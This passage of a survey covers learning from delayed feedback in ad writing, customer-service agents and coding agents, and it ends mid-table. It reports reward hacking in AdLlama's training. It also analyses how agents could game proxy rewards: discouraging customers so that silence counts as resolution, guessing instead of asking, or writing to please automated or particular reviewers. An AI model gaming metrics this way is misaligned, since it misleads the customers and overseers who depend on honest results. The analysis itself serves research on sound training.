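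None of these methods establishes that the advertisement caused the sale. Someone who has already decided to buy a sofa may click on an advertisement just to reach the shop, and the click still gets a positive label. By correcting for delay, the company can estimate how many sales will follow its clicks, but not how many it would have lost without the advertisements.

### An advertisement writer trained on past clicks

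The systems described so far estimate the value of a click on an existing advertisement. Meta has also used advertising results to train a language model, AdLlama, that writes the text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) calls the method *reinforcement learning with performance feedback*. An advertiser enters a text, AdLlama suggests variations, and the advertiser can choose or edit them, up to a total of five versions. Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

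Meta already had data from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and built about seven million pairs in which one text had a higher click rate than the other. They used the pairs to train a reward model $r$, which gives each text a score. The predicted chance that text $y_1$ beats text $y_2$ is

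$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

On new pairs of texts, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. Part of the reason may be noise in the click rates. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and get 2,000 views each, they will average 60 and 64 clicks. Chance alone would put the worse text ahead in roughly a third of such comparisons, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the recorded winner. The delivery system may also have shown the two texts to somewhat different people.

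Jiang and colleagues then used PPO, a policy gradient method, to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and training raised the scores. Penalties discouraged long texts and large departures from the original model. After a certain point, reward hacking set in: the scores kept rising, but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model, trained on separate data, and a small number of human judgments to choose a version from before the quality fell.

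Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Half got AdLlama, and half got a model that Meta had trained only to imitate good rewrites. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%). The increase was 13% without statistical adjustments for differences between advertisers, so it is fairly clear that AdLlama raised the click rate, but uncertain by how much.

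Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. But more variations also give the delivery system more texts to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better, and the test doesn't separate this effect from the effect of better text.

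### What learning from old results avoids

Jiang and colleagues describe their training as a single round of offline reinforcement learning, because the model learned from past results and didn't update while in use. This avoids several problems of online learning. The feedback had already arrived, so recent texts didn't look like failures just because people hadn't had time to respond. If Meta had trained on sales instead of clicks, it could have left out the most recent month of advertisements, whose sales might not all have arrived, and still had plenty of data.

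As with Meta's chatbot, the reward model can score any new text within moments, so AdLlama can write many versions of the same advertisement and learn from each. Training is on-policy because the current model writes the texts, but the scores are based on evidence from older, human-written texts. Failed attempts use computing time but never reach customers, and engineers can discard a bad version of the model before release.

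The drawback is that the reward model is trained only on advertisements that people wrote in the past. If AdLlama writes in a new style, the scores may be too high or too low, and nothing in the training corrects them. AdLlama also can't learn about new trends after release. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the process with results from AdLlama's own texts, which would bring it closer to online learning. Because the rounds would be separate, Meta could still wait for complete results and test each new version before releasing it.

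### More clicks and fewer sales

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used the click rate as a proxy for the conversion rate, because sales are so rare that conversion data are much noisier. Suppose 3% of people who see an advertisement click on it, and 10% of those buy, so 0.3% of viewers become customers. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting an increase in the click rate from 3.0% to 3.2% takes about 116,000 views per text, while detecting the same relative increase in the sale rate takes about 1.2 million.

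A writer that learns from clicks can therefore learn from far fewer views, but it may learn to attract people who are less likely to buy. A text that promises a "free gift" might raise the click rate from 3.0% to 3.3% while the share of clickers who buy falls from 10% to 8%. Clicks would rise by 10%, but sales would fall by 12%. The text would still get a higher score from the reward model and appear as an improvement in the ten-week test.

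Jiang and colleagues call the 6.7% increase a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the test didn't measure sales, so this follows only if the additional clicks lead to sales about as often as the others.

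## Customer-service agents told only whether the case was resolved

A customer who asks a support agent about a late refund usually leaves little evidence of whether the answer helped. A few write "thanks, that worked" or fill in a satisfaction survey, some come back with the same problem, and many stop writing. Companies that sell customer-service agents often label silent cases as successes and correct the label if the customer complains, whereas advertising companies that label clicks early count a click as a failure until a sale arrives.

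### Silence counted as success

Businesses that use Fin, a customer-service agent made by Intercom, pay $0.99 for each resolution. Intercom counts a *confirmed resolution* when the customer says the answer helped, and an *assumed resolution* when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. It therefore also counts a resolution when a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.

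Its competitor Zendesk has counted a case as resolved after 72 hours of silence if an AI evaluation finds the agent's reply relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates "contained" resolutions, where no person had to step in, from "verified" ones, where further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome. Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, but since May its headline resolution rate has included both. For a business with 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, the rate would have risen from 40% to 60% without any change in the agent.

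Suppose an agent solves 70% of cases. Of the customers whose problems it doesn't solve, 40% leave without replying and are counted as resolved. Of the customers whose problems it does solve, 5% write again and are counted as unresolved. The recorded resolution rate is then 78.5%. In the notation of Rad and colleagues, $J$ is 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.55, so training on these labels would still improve the agent, but comparing two versions would take about 2.7 times as many cases as with perfect labels.

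The greater danger is that the agent can change how many customers give up. A version that writes long, confident answers and never mentions human staff might solve only 65% of cases but discourage 80% of the customers it fails from replying. Its recorded resolution rate would be about 90%, because every customer who gives up silently is counted as a resolved case. This differs from voluntary-response bias in a thumbs-up score, which leaves silent users out.

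Training on billed resolutions could also discourage useful questions. If Fin asks a customer to clarify and gets no reply, Intercom records an abandoned conversation, but if Fin guesses at an answer and gets no reply, Intercom records a resolution. An agent trained to maximise resolutions could therefore learn to guess instead of asking, whereas Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how often customers stop replying even though their problem hasn't been solved. In a post on Intercom's user forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed 16 conversations marked as resolved and judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of them. In a later thread started by evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, another user reported only a handful of false resolutions among about 2,000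 conversations a month, mostly from people who ignored or disliked a correct answer. These are anecdotes from two businesses, and such audits can easily miss customers who gave up for good.

A customer who emails or telephones three days later starts a new conversation, so Intercom's correction doesn't apply. One commenter in the thread suggests matching customers across channels, flagging anyone who makes contact again within 72 hours or seven days, and reading a sample to separate old problems from new ones. The flags arrive late, so the newest conversations look more successful than they are. Advertisers see the opposite bias in their newest clicks. Another commenter points out that the business can check its payment records to see whether a refund the agent promised was paid, and this check doesn't depend on the customer writing back.

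VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Fin Apex, the model that writes answers for its customer-service agent Fin, using reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, nearly all English chat and email conversations run on the model. Intercom trains it between releases rather than updating it continuously. Intercom claims on Fin's product page that Apex 2.0 gets 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than its predecessor. Confirmed resolutions are a stricter measure than all resolutions, but Intercom gives no sample size there and doesn't explain whether silent customers count as successes in training.

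Fin's own guide, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, warns that a vendor has a conflict of interest when its AI grades its own work and the grade determines the bill. As a remedy, the guide proposes a quality score for every conversation, but the vendor's AI produces that score too. Fin says the score covers five times as many interactions as satisfaction surveys.

### Rules written after each case

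Companies can also learn from outcomes without retraining the model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent that had fixed weights but could write to and search a shared memory. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system, Spark.

Tablan and colleagues tested the agent on 97 simulated banking tasks. A language model played each customer, with a goal hidden from the agent. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and make changes in the bank's database, and it succeeded if the database ended in the correct state. The memory started empty. Each task was run four times, and all 97 had a first trial before any had a second.

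The experiment compared three agents. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between trials. The second agent was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. After a success, it wrote a rule of the form "when the customer wants this, do that". After a failure, it could record only what to avoid, because it still didn't know the right answer. The third agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, as it might from a human colleague.

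The agents could save rules only once a conversation was over and the verdict was known, which kept confident mistakes made along the way out of the memory. With Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, the results were:

| | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all trials | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved in trial 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
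| Tasks solved in trial 4 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Solved at least once, of the 84 the baseline never solved | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Successes repeated in the next trial | 61% | 88% | 65% |

Telling agents only whether the case was resolved raised their success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The smaller gain, 3.9 percentage points, is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2 points.

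Being told only whether a case was resolved helps most when the agent sometimes succeeds by itself, because it can then record what worked. On a task it always fails, it can only rule out one wrong approach at a time, and there are many wrong ways to handle a bank customer's request. A correction supplies the missing answer, as the programmer's finished code does for CodeBuddy. But the agent was less reliable at repeating successes that came from corrections, perhaps because solutions it hadn't discovered itself were harder to carry out.

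Tablan and colleagues repeated the comparison of no memory with corrections on Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 0.248 to 0.397, so the memory also helped a stronger model. They skipped the verdict-only test for Sonnet because of its cost, so the evidence that a one-bit verdict is enough comes from a single run of one model.

They also let each model read the finished memory that the other had built from corrections. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's memory, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. Mistral had reached only 17.0% with its own memory, but the comparison is uneven because Sonnet's memory was complete from the first trial, while Mistral had to build its own as it went. By its fourth trial with its own memory, Mistral was solving 23.7% of the tasks.

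### Repeated tasks and perfect verdicts

Each task came up four times, so the memory might have worked as a list of answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, that the agent had to recognise when a rule applied, and that the rules helped a different model. The last argument is weak because both models faced the same 97 tasks, and a stored correct answer would help either. The instructions for corrected failures even required the agent to copy the correct actions word for word.

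The first round is more informative. By the last tasks of that round, the agent had lessons from most of the others in its memory, yet over the whole round it succeeded about as often as it did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks had little in common. The experiment supports using such a memory for recurring requests, which are a large part of customer service, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

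The verdicts were also perfect, because a program compared the database with the known answer. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real verdicts arrive late, go missing or are wrong, and leave that problem to other parts of Spark. It could be serious for this design because, after a success, the agent saves a "verified rule" that later agents may not contradict or weaken. If the business counted silence as success, a wrong answer that made a customer give up would become a verified rule. Such a rule could do more harm than one bad label among thousands in a training set, because it can determine the answer whenever the situation recurs.

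### When stored experience makes an agent worse

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper mainly from Amazon Web Services, tested memory with much noisier outcomes. The agent looked at 20-day price charts of five large American technology companies and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over the next five days. It gathered experience on data from 2013 to 2016 and was tested on data from 2017. A foolish prediction can turn out to be correct, so one outcome reveals little about whether the reasoning was sound. Old rules can also become harmful as the market changes.

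Without memory, the agent predicted the direction correctly 51.2% of the time. When it wrote rules from its errors and kept them all, accuracy fell to 46.3%. Scoring the rules and rewriting the weak ones brought accuracy back to 51.1%, and a fuller curation system raised it to 56.5%.

Curation here means checking stored rules against later outcomes. For each batch of about 16 predictions, a second language model compared the agent's reasoning with and without the rules, and judged which rules had helped. The system added these judgments to a permanent log for each rule. It withdrew rules with consistently bad records but kept their logs, which made it less likely to create the same bad rule again. It also wrote broader guidance on which rule to follow when two conflicted and on when to make no prediction. Unlike curation, rewriting a rule makes its old record useless, because that record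 applies only to the old version.

The result covers five shares in a mostly rising market. The comparison doesn't include a forecaster that always predicts a rise, which might have done well in 2017. Still, all versions used the same base agent and years of experience, so the ten-point gap between keeping everything and full curation is good evidence that collecting experience isn't enough on its own.

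Curation would be slow for a support agent when the relevant cases are rare. Suppose customers report success 80% of the time when the agent follows a certain rule and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Confirming that the rule helps would take about 84 cases of each kind, by the standard sample-size formula. If the situation comes up ten times a month, collecting those cases would take almost 17 months, and the bank may have changed its policy by then.

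### Changing the weights after one attempt

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested weight updates on an agent that encounters each situation only once, as a support agent does. GRPO can't be used in this setting because it compares several attempts at the same task.

The system stores each conversation and its reward in a *replay buffer* so that training can reuse them many times. As the model's weights change, the stored conversations become off-policy, meaning that they came from an earlier version of the model. The system corrects for this with importance weights and limits the size of these weights. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, and the system loads the new adapter while the agent keeps working.

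The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, had to follow several rules at once while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. The attacker had up to three tries per situation and learned from the results. Fallah and colleagues used 100 situations in five groups of 20 and tested the agent after each group:

| | Success at the end | Success on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
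| Untrained model | 27.2% | – | – |
| Past feedback placed in the context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| Weights updated from rewards alone (two methods) | 43.9–49.0% | 37.0–37.6% | 5.4–8.3 points |
| Weights updated by self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

*Self-distillation*, like Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for follow-up messages, trains the model towards the predictions that a copy of it makes after reading the feedback. The feedback in this test was a standard text that reported success or failure and, after a failure, reminded the model that the user was attacking it and that its instructions came first. The feedback therefore contained slightly more than one bit of information. The reminder was useful because every user in the test was an attacker, but a bank's agent should not assume this about its customers.

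With self-distillation, keeping each conversation in the buffer for reuse over up to 50 updates, instead of just one, raised final success from 45.3% to 75.2%. One of the reward-only methods improved with reuse up to 25 updates but collapsed at 50. Fallah and colleagues found such limits by trying many settings on the benchmark. A business can't repeat past conversations with real customers to see which settings would make its agent collapse, so it would have to choose the settings in simulation and hope that they carry over.

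The table doesn't show that weight updates beat memory in general. The agent with feedback in its context received up to 20,000 tokens of raw records of past attacks, with the oldest dropped first. Tablan and colleagues' agents wrote short rules and searched for the relevant ones, which might have worked better here as well. The reward also came from an immediate automatic check. "Loss on earlier groups" covers only this one task, so it doesn't measure whether the agent became worse at others, such as explaining a mortgage.

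### From notes to weights

*Online Experiential Learning* combines the two approaches. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a paper from Microsoft Research, had small language models play two grid games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push a box onto a target. After a set of games, the model read the transcripts and wrote down what it had learned. Training then put those notes into its weights by reducing

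$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid e,x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the game so far, $e$ is the notes and $y$ is a reply from the model being trained. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much that model's next-token predictions differ from those of the teacher, a frozen copy that is given the notes. When the difference is small, the model plays without the notes much as it would with them. The method needs no numerical reward, and the trainer needs only the transcripts, not access to the game. That would suit a vendor whose agent works inside other companies' systems.

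In Sokoban, one model won 7.5% of games without experience, 18.2% with its notes in the context and 21.4% after training. Raw transcripts helped much less, with win rates of 10.9% in the context and 7.8% after training. Training also avoids a limit of written notes, which fill the context until adding more no longer helps. The model forgot little, as its score on a separate test of following instructions stayed close to the original. That score fell when the researchers instead trained the model to imitate replies written by the teacher.

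In Frozen Lake, the smallest model reached 31.1% after training on its own notes but only 22.7% with notes from a larger model. Dong, Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies were beyond the smaller one's abilities. Mistral did gain a lot from Sonnet's memory in the banking test, but the rules in that memory contained the exact actions the bank required, which a weaker model can copy more easily than it can carry out a strategy for a puzzle.

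Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 samples of play, on boards as small as three squares by three. The model also received a description of the result of every move, such as hitting a wall or reaching the goal. It gets no such description when a customer stops replying. Notes written from that conversation would contain the model's guess about what went wrong, or no mention of a problem if the model didn't detect one.

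### What each approach keeps and costs

| | Written rules (*Learning on the Job*) | Weight updates (*CLaaS*) | Notes, then weights (*Online Experiential Learning*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience used | 388 conversations per arrangement | 100 situations, once each | 1,280 or 6,400 samples per round |
| What the agent lost | 12% of successes not repeated in the next trial with verdicts, 35% with corrections | 4.2 points on earlier situations | little on a test of following instructions |
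| Cost of learning | an extra turn of writing after each conversation, and searches during later ones | a second high-end chip for training, at 5–10 seconds per update | 20 or 100 training steps per round, after the model writes its notes |

The losses aren't directly comparable because each team measured something different. The computing costs of *CLaaS* look modest, but they are for a small model and exclude the work of checking each new version. Tablan and colleagues list new evaluation and safety tests among the main burdens of updating weights, and Cursor tests Composer before each release. A memory can change without a new model release, but a bad rule in it can do as much damage as a bad weight update, so a careful business would test its memory too.

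Memory has a clearer advantage over training the model's weights when a verdict turns out to be wrong. Suppose a bank discovers in March that many customers who fell silent in January had given up. If it recorded which conversation each rule came from, it can delete the rules based on those customers and keep the rest. A bank that had instead trained the weights on those conversations would have to go back to the version from before January and repeat the later training without them.

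## Coding agents whose work is judged when it is merged or reverted

A software team keeps better records than a support desk. When a coding agent changes a program, the team's tools store the test results, the reviewers' comments and every later edit to the same lines. The company can check what happened to the change months later, whereas a bank can't do that for a customer who stopped writing to support. But the quickest feedback leaves out much of what the company wants to know, and each judgment covers a run of work that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

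### From passing tests to a late fault

An agent usually submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main code. Automatic tests run first, and then a reviewer merges the request or closes it. Someone may later *revert* the change (undo it completely) or rewrite some of its lines. Some faults take months to appear, such as a bug that stops invoices from going out in March.

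The simplest reward is 1 for a merged pull request and 0 for one closed without merging, with the 1 revoked if somebody later reverts the change. This reward makes the newest work look better than it is, because bad changes may not have been reverted yet. Counting silence as success creates the same bias for support agents.

Merge rates depend heavily on the setting. For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) collected pull requests from 256 established open-source projects in 2025. Their counts imply that these projects merged about 50% of agents' requests and 76% of humans'. Agents and humans may have attempted different kinds of work, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of relative skill.

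*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and pull requests per developer roughly doubled. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. AI-written pull requests had about the same merge rate as others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

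The share of requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, but this is weak evidence that the agents' changes were safe. He and colleagues counted reverts without tracing which changes they undid, and an increase in new requests lowers the share even if the number of reverts stays the same. They estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all requests rose to 1.8 times.

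Comparing agents by their revert rates is also slow if reverts are rare. Suppose a team reverts 1% of changes and a better agent would reduce this to 0.8%. Detecting the improvement would take about 39,600 changes per agent by the standard sample-size formula. The company averaged about 7,000 requests a month, so the comparison would have taken more than 11 months even if agents had written all of them.

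### What a merge leaves out

The company's requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half. The share of requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers reviewed 84% of requests, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. In those cases the merge reward depends largely on another model's output, so an agent trained on it would learn to write changes that the other model rates well.

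A merge rate can stay high while losing nearly all its value for training. Suppose that 80% of an agent's changes are good, and that reviewers merge 85% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. The difference between those two merge rates, $J$, is 0.25, and comparing two agents takes 16 times as many verdicts as it would with perfect reviewers. If the reviewers get tired and start merging 80% of the bad changes, the overall merge rate rises only from 80% to 84%, but $J$ falls to 0.05 and the comparison takes about 336 times as many verdicts as with perfect reviewers.

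Human code review has also thinned across the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), all of which develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers checked a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code, so reviewers seem to be writing less about all code. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI without any explicit review.

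A merge also doesn't measure how much time the review took. A change that a colleague approves in ten minutes earns the same reward as one that takes three afternoons of corrections. At He and colleagues' company, the load per reviewer doubled, and AI-written requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. In a survey of reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% called low-effort AI-generated requests from newcomers a major problem. A developer could subtract the reviewer's time from the reward, but the agent would then score best with reviewers who approve without reading.

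Differences in reviewers' taste add further noise to merge decisions. One reviewer rejects any function longer than a screen, while another rejects the small helper functions the first asked for. If the agent can see who will review its work, it may learn to write to that reviewer's taste, which raises the merge rate without improving the program.

### How long the code lasts

Pleasing a reviewer has less influence on whether code survives after the merge than on whether it is merged. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge. They separated Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous engineer, from assistants such as Copilot and Codex, whose users start and review each task. With each pull request weighted equally, later edits had changed or deleted 34.5% of the human lines, 24.1% of the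 supervised assistants' lines and 38.0% of Devin's.

Among the lines that did change, the median time to the change was about 40 days. A product with Cursor's five-hour training cycle would have released about 190 newer versions by then.

An edit to a line of code is also poor evidence that the line was wrong. Only 35.6% of the edits to agents' code fixed bugs, compared with 32.5% for human code, and slightly more of them improved or extended the program. A reward that penalized every edit would teach an agent to prefer working on parts of the program that nobody will need to change.

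Studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects and found that agents' lines were later edited at about the same overall rate as human ones, but received corrective edits, mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. Agents' code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more work without review.

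Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method. Across projects, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. They also re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data, and the result on bug fixes depended on the method used to separate fixes from other edits. Keyword rules matched human judgments poorly, while language models matched them about as well as two people's judgments match each other.

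A developer who rewards an agent for code that survives has to make the same choices. In the first study, Devin's largest pull request contained 41.6% of its lines, so if each surviving line earned a reward, reformatting that code once could decide Devin's score.

### One verdict for 100,000 tokens

Even an accurate decision to merge or revert applies to the whole change, which sometimes includes work the agent didn't do. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that a person had also made substantial changes in 22% and had made all the changes in another 6%.

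Credit is hard to assign within the agent's own work because each task takes many steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. A typical task from SWE-bench, a test built from real software issues, takes 20 to 100 or more turns and 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens. In each turn the agent writes something, usually a command, and gets a result back. GRPO gives every turn equal credit, so one bad command at turn 3 lowers the probability of dozens of good ones after it.

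Consider a short run in which an agent has to correct the total in a sales report. Similar attempts succeed half the time, but here a reviewer closes the request, so the reward is 0 and equal credit gives every step 0 − 0.5. A *value estimate* $V(s)$ is the predicted chance of success from situation $s$, and it allows a separate credit for each step:

$$c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

| Step | Estimated chance of success afterwards | Equal credit | Credit from value estimates |
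|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report's code | 50% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Finds the function that adds up the sales | 70% | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Changes the rounding, though the fault is in the currency conversion | 20% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Writes a test for the rounding | 10% | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Submits the change, which the reviewer closes | 0% | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Giving every step equal credit discourages the useful search as much as the wrong edit. Using value estimates instead gives the search positive credit and the edit most of the negative credit. These credits add up to −0.5, the result minus the average.

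One source of the percentages is a *critic*, a second network that learns from past runs to predict success. A critic needs no further attempts, but it only predicts outcomes and doesn't establish what caused them. If requests that touch the payment code often fail, the predicted chance of success falls when the agent opens that code, even if opening it was the right decision.

The trainer can also retry from a chosen step, for example by restoring the files as they were after the search, letting the agent finish ten times, and counting the successes. This tests the step's consequences directly, but ten retries give only a rough estimate. The 20-point rise after the search could easily be chance, while the 50-point drop after the edit is much less likely to be. Retries also use many tokens. In one setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, so eight retries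 from every turn would use roughly 33 million tokens on a single task. AgentPRM, one of the surveyed methods, trains a critic instead and reportedly needs an eighth as many samples.

Step-level rewards replace the forecast with a score for each step. In mathematics, a checker can often tell whether a line follows from the one before. A coding agent's steps are harder to judge because the value of a search depends on what it finds. Some methods check the steps that have a testable result and use a language model to score the rest. Adding up the scores lets an agent offset a mistake with many safe steps. PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning, instead values a position by the lowest score among the steps still to come, so a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 has a value of 0.1 at the start.

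Some methods evaluate an agent's choices after the result is known. They may give a critic the correct answer, or use a language model to predict how the run would have gone with a different choice. These methods are attractive for live work because they need only the record of the run, but the quality of the predictions is limited by the language model.

Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from the log alone whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts the build server exactly when it is overloaded, the log doesn't show the load, and every build succeeds. The overloaded builds might have failed without the restart. Or they might have succeeded anyway, and a restart on a quiet day would have broken the build. The logs would be identical in both cases, so more logs of the same kind can't settle the question.

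### Training towards a hint

Unlike a number, a bug report often shows what the agent should have done. *On-policy self-distillation* uses such text much as *CLaaS* used its feedback, but applies it to one point in a long run. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training with this kind of textual feedback.

Suppose the invoice agent wrote its scheduling code at turn 40, and the fault was discovered in March. An engineer or another model first writes a hint, such as "store the time in UTC, which has no clock changes". The trainer takes the saved text of the run up to turn 40 and has the current model write that turn again without the hint. It then gives a frozen copy of the model the same text plus the hint, and computes how likely the copy would have been to write each token. Where the current model gives "local" 80% and "UTC" 10%, the copy might give them 15% and 75%. Training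 moves the current model's probabilities towards the copy's, so it becomes more likely to choose UTC without a hint.

This is on-policy because the model being trained writes the text that the copy scores, even if an older version did the original work. The other 63 turns stay as they are, so training doesn't penalize the good searches and tests.

Someone still has to solve the credit assignment problem by finding turn 40. If the cause was the colleague's edit in January, the hint trains the agent to fix something that wasn't its mistake. The method also relies on the model understanding the hint. If the hint is too narrow, the agent may learn a habit such as adding time-zone code to programs that don't need it.

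### A second attempt after reflection

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task and receives a reward and some text about what happened. If the attempt went badly, the model writes a reflection on how to improve, then tries the same task again with the reflection in its context. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection, and a final step trains it to reproduce successful second attempts when given only the task. Useful reflections are also stored in a memory for later tasks.

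Unlike on-policy self-distillation, this last step trains the model on off-policy text, because the model wrote the text with the reflection in its context and learns to imitate it without the reflection. Shi and colleagues added safeguards to keep training stable.

They compared the method with ordinary GRPO on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching for several facts. The models had 4 billion parameters (Qwen) and 7 billion (Olmo), and both methods got about the same amount of computation per task. The last column shows a version that made a second attempt after reading the record of the first, but without writing a reflection:

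| Final reward, from 0 to 1 | GRPO | With reflection | Second attempt, no reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frozen Lake, Olmo | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The headline gain of 81 points comes from one model on one puzzle, where GRPO had learned almost nothing. About two-thirds of that gain remained when the model retried without reflecting, so much of the benefit there came from trying again and imitating successful attempts. But on Frozen Lake, Qwen did worse when it retried without reflecting than when it was trained with GRPO. Removing the memory had a smaller effect, and Olmo scored slightly higher on Sokoban without it, perhaps because the memory preserved bad advice.

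The experiment included no coding tasks. A coding agent could reflect on a failed test and try again immediately, but a reviewer won't judge a second version of every change just for training.

### Choosing a setting from the total score

Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set a more modest goal in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*. Their system learns which of eight *activation steering* settings to use at each turn, without changing the model's weights. Activation steering adjusts the numbers inside the network while it runs. Here it restrains signals associated with overthinking or acting too hastily, and the settings differ in how strongly they restrain them.

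The system gets one result per task, and a task may take more than 200 turns. Before each turn, it computes a *hint* for every setting, in this case a number that predicts how well the setting would keep the signals within their normal range. The system favours settings with high hints and uses the result of the task to correct the hints.

The correction is possible because the system tends to keep the same setting throughout a task. It draws its random numbers once per task instead of once per turn, so its choice changes only when the hints shift enough. When one setting lasts the whole task, any difference between the result and the sum of the hints must be due to that setting. Suppose the hints add up to 6, the result is 5, and the setting had a 50% chance of lasting throughout. The system records an error of −1/0.5 = −2 when the setting lasts and 0 when it doesn't, so the average over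 many tasks is the true error of −1.

The mathematical guarantee improves as the hints become more accurate. For $K$ settings, the regret against the best single setting grows in proportion to $\sqrt{KV}$, apart from a smaller term. Here $V$ is the sum of the hints' squared errors, with longer tasks weighted more heavily. Luan and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this main term by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

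They tested the system with Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89:

| Share of tasks solved | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Best fixed setting | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| One setting chosen per task, without hints | 62.0% | 31.5% |
| Setting chosen each turn, with hints | 65.0% | 34.8% |

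Steering itself accounts for most of the improvement. The learning system's lead over the best fixed setting is 15 tasks in 500 on the first benchmark and 2 in 89 on the second, and differences this small could be due to chance. The system also received each result before it began the next task, whereas with real merges an agent would start many more tasks before it received the first result.

### What a team can repeat

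A software team can restore its files to any earlier state, but it can't restore the reviewer's first impression or the months after the merge. This determines which methods can learn directly from live work:

| Method | What it needs | Direct use on live merges |
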